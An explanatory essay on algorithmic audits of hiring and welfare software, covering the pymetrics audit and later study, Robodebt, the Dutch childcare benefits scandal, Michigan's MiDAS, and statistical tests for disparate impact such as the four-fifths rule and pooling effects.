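# Why algorithmic audits are needed, and how far they serve their purposes

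## What is an algorithmic audit, and what purposes is it given?

An algorithmic audit is an assessment of a specific automated system against stated expectations. It is done by people separate from those who built the system, and is meant to inform consequences for the system or whoever runs it. Auditors examine software that screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims, allocates medical care or ranks what people see online. Journalists and academics have done many audits on their own initiative, and New York City and the European Union have since made some audits compulsory.

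One example of an algorithm to audit is the screening service that the start-up pymetrics sold to employers, in which applicants play a dozen short online games. A model compares each applicant's play with that of high-performing employees in the same role, typically 50 to 100 of them, and sorts applicants into three tiers: "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" and "Not Recommended" (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). Employers seldom consider applicants in the bottom tier any further. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that the average position drew 2,404 applications, which is too many for recruiters to read by hand.

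Software of this kind is an automated decision system, which means it makes or substantially shapes a decision about a person. The pymetrics tool's output largely determined whom a recruiter would consider, although the tool itself never hired anybody. Other vendors use different data. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) reports that Eightfold, whose clients include Microsoft and PayPal, scores each candidate from zero to five for fit with a job. Kulp also reports that most job seekers do not know when such software is involved in the decision.

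### The definition and its parts

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates "articulated expectations" and whose aim is accountability, whether or not the auditor says so. The definition has to be broad because they reviewed 341 academic audit studies alongside the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

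Independence in this definition means that the audit team or the audit process is separate from the engineers' work of building the system, so the auditor may work for the same company. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of the word, and it does not specify who pays for the audit.

An audit has to target a specific system, ideally one already in use. Auditors can sometimes test a substitute. For example, the auditors of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software it relies on. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies in which researchers tested prototypes they had trained themselves.

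Expectations can be as exact as a numerical threshold in hiring law or as loose as a list of ethical principles. Without any expectations, an auditor can measure a system's results but can't tell whether they are bad.

Accountability is a relationship in which an organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. An assessment counts as an audit only if it is meant to inform such a judgement. This part of the definition is the hardest to apply, because the aim can be unstated. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, Birhane and colleagues found the word "accountability" in 14% of abstracts and some form of "bias" in 32.5%, so a reader must often infer what the auditors wanted to happen. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, still quotes the definition unchanged.

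The definition excludes a developer's own tests. For example, before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on the gameplay of earlier players whose race and gender it knew, typically more than 10,000 of them, and held the model back if one group passed at a much lower rate than another. The company's data scientists ran these tests as part of making the product. Wilson and colleagues conducted an audit in the summer of 2020, when they checked whether the tests worked as the company described.

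An impact assessment is mostly a forecast of whom a planned system might affect and how, which the organisation usually writes before anything is running. An auditor examines a system that exists. A transparency report is an organisation's description of its own system, which readers must interpret for themselves. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, sees the underlying problem as unequal knowledge. Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) observes that developers know more about a system than the companies that buy it, and that those companies know more than their customers or the authorities. Compulsory disclosure could narrow this gap. An audit narrows it by having a specialist inspect the system and tell the others what it does.

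People sometimes use these words interchangeably. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) found no consensus between policymakers and practitioners on what an algorithmic audit is, or even on what to call it.

### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine a system that another team built. They have the best access to the code and the best chance of getting a fault repaired, but companies rarely publish the findings. Some findings became public in 2018, when news outlets reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible.

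In a commissioned audit, the audited organisation chooses and pays an outside firm or research team. The consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring company HireVue under this arrangement. The pymetrics audit was also commissioned, since Northeastern University signed a contract with the company and accepted payment as a grant.

An outside audit involves no contract with the company being audited. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the app recommended to them. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over the cheapest rates. Journalists and academics usually lack the regulator's legal powers, and Birhane and colleagues describe them as short of access and exposed to retaliation from the companies they study.

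Writers on the subject label these arrangements inconsistently, and the commissioned audit causes most of the trouble.

| | Birhane and colleagues | Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini | *Can AI be Auditable?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff (internal audit) | internal | first-party | internal |
| Hired firm (commissioned audit) | internal | second-party | external |
| No contract (outside audit) | external | third-party | external |

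Many laws call the hired firm "independent". Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, uses the term "independent auditors", but Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they are under contract to the platform. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reserve "third-party" for auditors without a contract, but also use it for the audits that New York City requires, which employers or vendors commission. A reader who sees "independent" or "third-party" on an audit report still needs to find out who chose and paid the auditor.

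### Four stages

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them. The pymetrics case shows what each stage involves.

Auditors begin with harms discovery, in which they decide which system to examine, whom it might hurt and how. People whom a system has already harmed may bring it to the auditors' attention. Somebody first has to know that the system exists, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) points out that this is not always clear. In the pymetrics case, the company and the auditors negotiated the scope in advance and settled on five questions, including whether the models used race or gender directly as inputs and whether an employer could get a biased model past the company's checks.

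Pymetrics had adopted the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The auditors agreed beforehand not to dispute that choice. They also accepted the company's seven categories, five for race and ethnicity and two for gender, and agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women.

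Performance analysis is the part of an audit most people picture. Wilson and colleagues read the source code in eight working files, seven of them from completed client projects. They fed the system deliberately skewed data about an employer's existing staff and could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it. They were concerned that some groups had more missing gameplay data than others, but different ways of filling the gaps made no substantive difference to compliance. They did find a weakness in the reliance on staff, because nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from uploading an unchecked model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged a reasonable safeguard.

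Then the auditors communicate the results, and may press for change. The audience might be the public, a regulator or a few managers. The pymetrics auditors' contract required them to give the company a report for its clients, and the two sides agreed only later to publish a paper together. On this view, an audit that stops at the measurements is unfinished. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* makes the same point and calls it the most important one about audits.

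### Two ancestors

Algorithmic audits derive partly from financial audits, in which an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules with the company's cooperation. In the United States, laws including the Securities Act of 1933 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 govern financial audits. Algorithm auditors have adopted the name and some of its prestige, but they lack the institutions that support financial auditors, who belong to a regulated profession with settled standards. In 2022 the DRCF found that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could set up as an algorithm auditor without a check on their quality. It concluded that without an agreed standard, an auditor can offer advice but not assurance, meaning a verdict that other people can rely on.

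The other ancestor is paired testing, which grew out of the civil rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s. New US laws banned racial discrimination in housing and employment, but not everyone obeyed them. Auditors therefore sent out actors of different races who reported similar incomes and backgrounds and asked about the same kinds of home. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, on average, landlords turned Black applicants away more often and quoted them higher rents. The method works even when auditors don't know what the landlord is thinking. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied it to internet platforms, whose code is also hidden from auditors.

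The two traditions are hard to combine because a financial audit depends on the company opening its books, while a paired test depends on the landlord not knowing about it. Wilson and colleagues tried to do both. They accepted the contract and the access to code, but kept their test methods secret from pymetrics until they had finished. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which concerns social media platforms, instead proposes keeping compliance audits and adding separate testing from the outside, because platforms change their behaviour over time in ways that a conventional audit has trouble capturing.

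### What people want from audits

The purposes given for audits overlap, but they serve different audiences, and achieving each one requires something different to happen after the audit.

People affected by a system want accountability, as do the campaigners, journalists and academics who take up their cause. For an audit to lead to accountability, its findings must reach a body that has power over the organisation and is willing to use it. *Can AI be Accountable?* argues that accountability must include sanctions. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring tools, concluded that auditing will not produce accountability on its own. The people the DRCF consulted complained that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no way to obtain redress.

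Preventing harm matters to the same people and to developers, who can use an audit as feedback. An audit before release can keep a faulty system from reaching anyone, while an audit of a running system can at best stop the harm from continuing. In both cases, someone has to repair the system or withdraw it, as Amazon did.

Civil rights agencies, researchers and the groups at risk want audits to detect discrimination. An auditor with the right data can compare thousands of decisions, while a rejected applicant sees only one. The analysis itself achieves much of this purpose, provided the auditor knows the applicants' race and sex and groups the decisions sensibly. The finding still has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a regulator or a lawyer.

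Regulators want to verify legal compliance, and organisations want to demonstrate it. An audit can serve these purposes only if the legal requirement is precise enough to test and an authority responds when a system fails. Members of the DRCF judge the whole process by which an organisation reaches a decision, including any human review, so an audit of the software alone may not show whether the organisation complies with the law.

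An example from the DRCF shows the difference between internal assurance and public trust. A supermarket uses facial recognition to judge whether customers are old enough to buy alcohol. Its managers need to know that the system is accurate and will not put them in breach of equality law. A private report is enough for that, if they are prepared to change or drop the system when the audit finds problems. Customers want to know that the shop will treat them fairly, so they need published results and an auditor they have reason to believe. The system must also deserve their trust. Otherwise the result is audit washing, the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to a bad system. A published audit puts pressure on the shop where customers can go elsewhere, but job applicants can seldom avoid a hiring tool, because the employer chooses it.

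The pymetrics audit served some of these purposes much better than others. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the company had passed, subject to the limits they stated. This gave employers considering the service useful assurance that the promised checks existed and were hard to evade. But the auditors did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, and they did not audit the company's yearly checks on how its models treated real applicants.

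Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records of real applicants, about 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, every racial group they studied cleared the four-fifths threshold. But when they tested each job separately, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the 772 positions with enough data to test. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This does not show that the earlier audit was wrong, because Wilson and colleagues had studied a handful of models and the company's test on past players, and had warned that those players might not resemble the people who would apply for a given job. But a Black applicant could not have learned from that audit whether the model for a particular job was fair.

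The audit also did little for public trust. Geiger and colleagues report that Pymetrics advertised itself as independently audited, but researchers in the field objected that the company had helped set the audit's scope and that its employees had co-written the paper.

In Gender Shades, an outside audit from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female and found them least accurate on women with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and a follow-up audit two years later found no significant gaps in the systems the first had tested. Gender Shades worked as a way to detect discrimination and get it repaired. But Geiger and colleagues note that critics who objected to any police use of facial recognition had never wanted a more accurate version of it.

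## Why are complaints, lawsuits and developers' own tests not enough?

People who object to an automated decision can complain, appeal or sue, and developers usually test their software before anyone relies on it. The harm-prevention argument for audits is that these safeguards miss some faults, and that an auditor could find faults before they hurt many people.

Complaints depend on what the affected person knows. Most job seekers, Kulp reported, do not know when software has scored them, so they cannot complain about it. Those who do know still see only their own result, and they cannot tell from one rejection whether the system is biased or the employer had two thousand other applicants. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that discrimination shows up only when someone compares many people's outcomes. They add that relying on individuals to check their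 own decisions deals poorly with errors in the individual's favour.

A lawsuit can force an organisation to hand over its records. But a plaintiff needs some evidence to get that far, and the organisation holds most of it. A ruling may also come years after the harm.

Automation makes delays in correcting errors more harmful. If a caseworker misreads a rule, she gets her cases wrong, but her colleagues may still apply it correctly. If a programmer writes the same misreading into software, everyone the rule covers gets the wrong answer until somebody changes the code.

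Developers can test a system early enough to prevent harm, but their tests may not match real use. For example, pymetrics tested its models on past players of its games, who may differ from the people the models go on to assess. Kroll and colleagues point out that a decision system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Developers also tend to test whether the software does what its designers intended, so a bad rule will pass if the programmers have coded it correctly.

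An auditor with access to the organisation's records can check its decisions against what the law or the facts required, but the check prevents harm only if somebody acts on the findings. Three failures in public administration test both claims.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used automated income checks to claim money back from welfare recipients, in a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the Department of Human Services invited them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the department demanded repayment.

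Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits. Averaging spread her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. The method was accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that it worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Some of the alleged debts dated from 2010–11, so people had to look for payslips several years old.

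The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A July 2023 statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

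Complaints did expose the fault. By the end of 2016, about eighteen months after the scheme began, critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April he concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed.

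Recipients' appeals did not stop it either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears challenges to welfare decisions, ruled against averaging, and similar decisions followed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its practice. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. The claimants won their own cases, but other recipients did not learn that a tribunal had rejected the method.

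In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero.

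An auditor could easily have found the error by taking a few hundred debts, obtaining the payslips and checking whether the money was owed. But some officials already knew about the legal problem, so a lack of knowledge was not the main issue. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in 2015 a manager in Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It also found that in 2017 a senior official in Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

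However, some of the people who needed this knowledge lacked it. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection. The Commission cleared four of the six people it investigated of corrupt conduct. One of the four was Scott Morrison, the minister at the time, and the Commission found that the departments had failed to advise him properly. It also described the branch that developed the scheme as profoundly ignorant of social security law. If an audit had been published before launch, ministers and the public might have learned what a few officials knew.

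Whether an audit did so would have depended on its terms. In February 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC for A$853,859 to conduct what the proposal called an "independent review" of its compliance work. This was close to a commissioned audit of Robodebt, but its scope left out the most important calculation, because it did not include the accuracy of debts calculated by averaging. A month later, an official wrote that his superior wanted to know "how we can increase revenue while minimising outlays". The superior then suggested detailed changes to PwC's presentation for the minister's office. The Royal Commission found that the department paid the full fee without receiving the final report.

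The Ombudsman had no client to please, but he relied on departments for the relevant documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal duty on departments to help his investigations, and a power to obtain information equivalent to the Auditor-General's. The government had carried out both recommendations by February 2026. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and their fairness. In its response in November 2023, the government said it would consider this, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

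Independent legal advice, a much simpler check, might have been enough. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent advice, sought before the proposal went to cabinet, would very likely have prevented the proposal from being approved unless the law was changed. The software calculated the averages as its designers intended, so auditors who checked only the code could have passed it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

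The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

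The risk model caused only part of the harm. The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. Officials treated small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, as grounds to reclaim a full year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the government has since recognised considerably more as victims.

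Parents complained and went to court, but lost for years. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the families kept pressing their cases, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament pursued the story. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

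An auditor with a list of the model's inputs would have noticed at once that nationality was among them, and removing it would have been easy. Parents under investigation would have had much more trouble discovering this, because they could not see their scores or learn what had raised them.

The repayment rule was a separate problem. Officials and judges believed the law required it, and it would have ruined families however the tax authority chose whom to investigate. Officials were also warned about their treatment of parents. In March 2017 one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the first payments came more than two years later. An audit of the model would probably have made the selection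 of parents for investigation fairer without ending the excessive demands for repayment.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with records from employers and looked for discrepancies that might indicate fraud. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many of these went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and the system could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Claimants who sued in federal court also alleged that the software made a version of the Australian error, spreading a person's earnings over a whole quarter, including weeks when they had no work.

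Until August 2015, MiDAS could make a fraud finding without any human review. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

At that error rate, an auditor would have needed only a small random sample. About 46 of every 50 findings would have been wrong, and a caseworker could have checked that many against the files within weeks. The developer's tests would have been less informative if they only confirmed that the system flagged discrepancies, because it did flag them but wrongly treated a discrepancy or an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty.

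Claimants' lawyers, a university legal clinic and local journalists exposed the problem. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings several months after a federal lawsuit began in April 2015. The state's Auditor General published reports on the agency in 2016, too late to prevent the accusations. In a separate case that also began in 2015, the state agreed in 2022 to settle for US$20 million.

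It is harder to say whether the agency would have acted on an earlier audit. It collected the penalties, so it had a financial reason not to look for false accusations. Claimants were already winning reversals on appeal, but each appeal concerned one person, and officials could treat it as an isolated mistake. They would have found a figure of 93% very difficult to explain that way. Of the three cases, MiDAS best supports the argument that audits prevent harm, because a simple count could have shown the scale of the failure years earlier. The count would still have had to reach a legislature or a federal agency able to make Michigan stop.

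### Verifiable design or checking outcomes?

Scholars who agree that automated decisions need oversight disagree about how much an inspection can achieve after a system is built. Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, doubt that such inspections are enough. They want designers to build systems that let operators prove they followed the rules.

Source code is difficult to read, even for experts. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used internet security software, went unnoticed for two years although anybody could inspect the code. With machine learning, the code may reveal only how the system learns, not the rule it has learned from the data. Running the program tells an auditor more, but only about the inputs they try. Even a very slightly different input could produce an unexpected result.

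Testing also has a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack: no general method can correctly decide whether every program has it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that testing can still establish useful facts about particular programs, especially those designed to be easy to test. The theorem rules out a universal test for a property such as fairness, but an auditor could still have checked 50 fraud findings in Michigan.

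They define an audit more narrowly than Birhane and colleagues do, as an examination of a system's inputs and outputs without access to its workings. Such an audit can show that a system treats two people differently, but not why. This criticism applies less to an auditor who has the code, as the pymetrics auditors did.

What they propose instead is "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation applies the same rule to everybody and fixed that rule before it knew whom it would affect. One way to prove this is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

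1. Before making any decisions, an agency runs its decision software through a mathematical procedure that produces a short code, the commitment, and a separate key.
2. The agency publishes the commitment. Nobody can work out the software from it.
3. If a dispute arises, the agency gives a court the software and the key. The court checks them against the published commitment, and they will match only if the agency has not changed the software.

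The agency can also commit to the data and the result in each case. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can then help show that the result followed from the rule while keeping the rule or the personal data secret. This would be useful where publishing the rule would help people cheat, as with the selection of tax returns for inspection. It would also show whether the agency used the code in a particular person's case, which no one can tell from reading the code.

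Kroll and colleagues say that verified software may still match a specification that is unlawful or bad policy. With their tools, the Australian government could have proved that it averaged everyone's income in the same way, and every debt would have been just as unlawful. An agency can also destroy the key or refuse to hand it over, so a court still needs the power to penalise it.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that designers cannot prevent discrimination by technical means alone, because many of its causes lie outside the code. She takes up an example from Kroll and colleagues, a hiring model that wrongly learns from biased data that women are weak candidates. They suggest hiring some low-scoring candidates at random, observing how they perform and updating the model. Kim objects that this works only if the employer measures performance fairly. If prejudiced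 supervisors write the ratings, or harassment makes it harder for women to do their jobs, the new data will repeat the old bias and may reinforce it.

Kim raises the same difficulty about rules that require a system to treat similar people similarly. An employer must first decide what makes two applicants similar. If it chooses leadership but measures it by the opinions of managers who underrate women, the software could satisfy the rule and still discriminate. Kim concludes that someone has to examine the results for each race and sex, since even careful designers may not foresee the problem. She concedes that such an audit cannot identify exactly how the discrimination arises.

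They also disagree about American law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this unlawfully discriminated against the candidates who had done well. Kroll and colleagues infer that an organisation that discovers bias in its algorithm after using it may not be allowed to correct it, which would leave an audit with little purpose. They think it is safest to build in fairness from the start.

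Kim thinks this misreads the case. The firefighters had studied for a particular exam on announced terms, and the city took away results they had already earned. An employer that changes its hiring software for future applicants takes nothing from anyone in particular, and applicants have no right to expect the software to stay the same. She cites a 2013 appeals court decision that allowed Buffalo to adopt a new police promotion exam, even if one of its motives was a more racially balanced result. Her reading seems better for future decisions, but cancelling results that people have already received carries more legal risk.

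Kroll and colleagues are right that auditors often find that nobody kept the necessary evidence, that designers can prevent this with little extra work if they plan for it, and that good audit results do not guarantee the next decision. Kim is right that proving a system treats people consistently does not show that it treats them fairly, and that finding unforeseen harm requires checking what happens to people. The two approaches are compatible, and Kroll and colleagues say that their tools can work alongside audits. In all three public failures, checking outcomes would have been the more useful approach, because the harm came from rules that the authorities had chosen and applied on a large scale.

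## How can an audit reveal discrimination that no individual can see?

A rejected applicant could get a full explanation of her own score and still not know how the hiring tool treated people of other races. Auditors can find out in four main ways. They can send in matched test applications, compare how often a system selects people from each group, compare how often it makes errors about each group, or check whether the quantity it predicts reflects what the organisation cares about. Each method can miss discrimination that another would find.

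### Matched applications

Matched applications work like the paired housing tests, except that auditors submit written applications from invented, equally qualified job applicants instead of sending actors. A name can be enough to suggest an applicant's race. Bommasani and colleagues describe the largest study of this kind, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. The economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions.

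A single pair of equally good applications proves little, since the employer may have to choose one of them. But if auditors assign names at random across thousands of applications, a consistent gap in callbacks is strong evidence that the names caused it.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination. A callback also reflects the employer's whole hiring process, so the auditor cannot tell whether a recruiter or software rejected the applicant.

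Some tools never use an applicant's name. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played the company's games, so two fictitious applicants with different names and identical play would have received identical scores. An auditor has to examine outcomes for real applicants to learn whether such a tool disadvantages a racial group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which a matched test is designed to detect, means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a practice appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. For example, a minimum height for police officers excludes more women than men.

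To look for disparate impact, an auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the system advances. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. This is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of disparate impact under the four-fifths rule. US regulators also call disparate impact "adverse impact".

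The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test, so an employer can fail it without breaking the law or pass it and still lose in court. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) says only that agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

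Small samples make the impact ratio unreliable. If an even-handed tool gives every applicant from two groups a 50% chance of advancing, and ten people from each group apply, luck alone will push the ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time. With 100 people from each group, this happens about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never happens.

With large numbers, the ratio can miss a real gap. Suppose 5,000 people from each group apply, and the tool advances 50% of one group and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.84, which passes. But chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups this large, and the gap means that 400 fewer people from the second group advance.

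Auditors can deal with the first problem by adding a test of statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and a second number, z, was at least 1.96. The formula for z divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would be at least 1.96 or at most −1.96 only about 5% of the time. If 4 of 10 applicants from one group advance and 6 of 10 from another, the impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If 40 of 100 and 60 of 100 advance, the ratio is the same but z rises to 2.8.

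Groups get small quickly when auditors look at combinations of traits, such as Black women over 50. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that in these small groups, standard measures often show violations that are essentially noise. He proposes calculating the smallest gap the data could reveal for each group. If a group is too small to reveal even a serious gap, the auditor should not report that the tool treated it fairly.

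### How pooling hides a disparity

The impact ratio also depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
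| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and with z at 2.8, chance is an unlikely explanation. Pooling the two jobs gives a ratio of 1. That figure is arithmetically correct, but group B applicants are still at a disadvantage for the finance job.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the Stanford-led study of pymetrics, gave a similar example and said it was roughly the pattern the researchers had found. The 4.2 million applications in the company's records came from 3,372,132 people, who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records included each application's score and recommendation, and the applicant's race if self-reported. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto the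 findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, the highest rate, and 52.5% of Black applicants, the lowest of the four groups studied. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested positions separately, they included only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they also applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions flagged. The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82 of 772, or the 10.62% reported earlier. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883.

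In all, 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. Dunham reports 26% and 15%, but those figures are shares of applications, not of people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

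Sorting the positions into broad occupations revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering. Combining race and sex, which the earlier pymetrics auditors had agreed not to do, revealed more of it. About half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, because an auditor who compares more groups tends to find a higher top rate to measure the others against.

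Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, but in the guidance for its mandatory bias audits, New York City appears to tell vendors to pool data from different employers.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not report their race. The researchers expect that this made them underestimate the total harm, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few people reported their race. But applicants who answered may also differ from those who did not. The study covers a single vendor with an unusual, game-based method, so the percentages may not hold for tools that read CVs.

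### Rejection by one employer after another

The pymetrics records also showed how the same person fared with different employers, which an audit of a single employer could not show. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If four employers made independent decisions at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. In a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate, the researchers again found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce.

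One reason is that pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. When an applicant tried another employer in that time, a similar model scored the same gameplay, though she might have thought she was getting a fresh assessment. In 42 cases, different companies were using the same model.

The researchers ran the same comparison on the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent out. In that data, the number of people rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the extra rejections come from employers sharing a vendor. But the two studies differ in other ways, including the kinds of job and the countries, and the researchers had to treat similar fictitious CVs as belonging to one person.

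Some people might face repeated rejection because they suit none of the jobs. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely to jobs like those they had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

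The study's most quoted figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that is about 20 people. The result for four positions is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to that many. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether they would have been rejected repeatedly.

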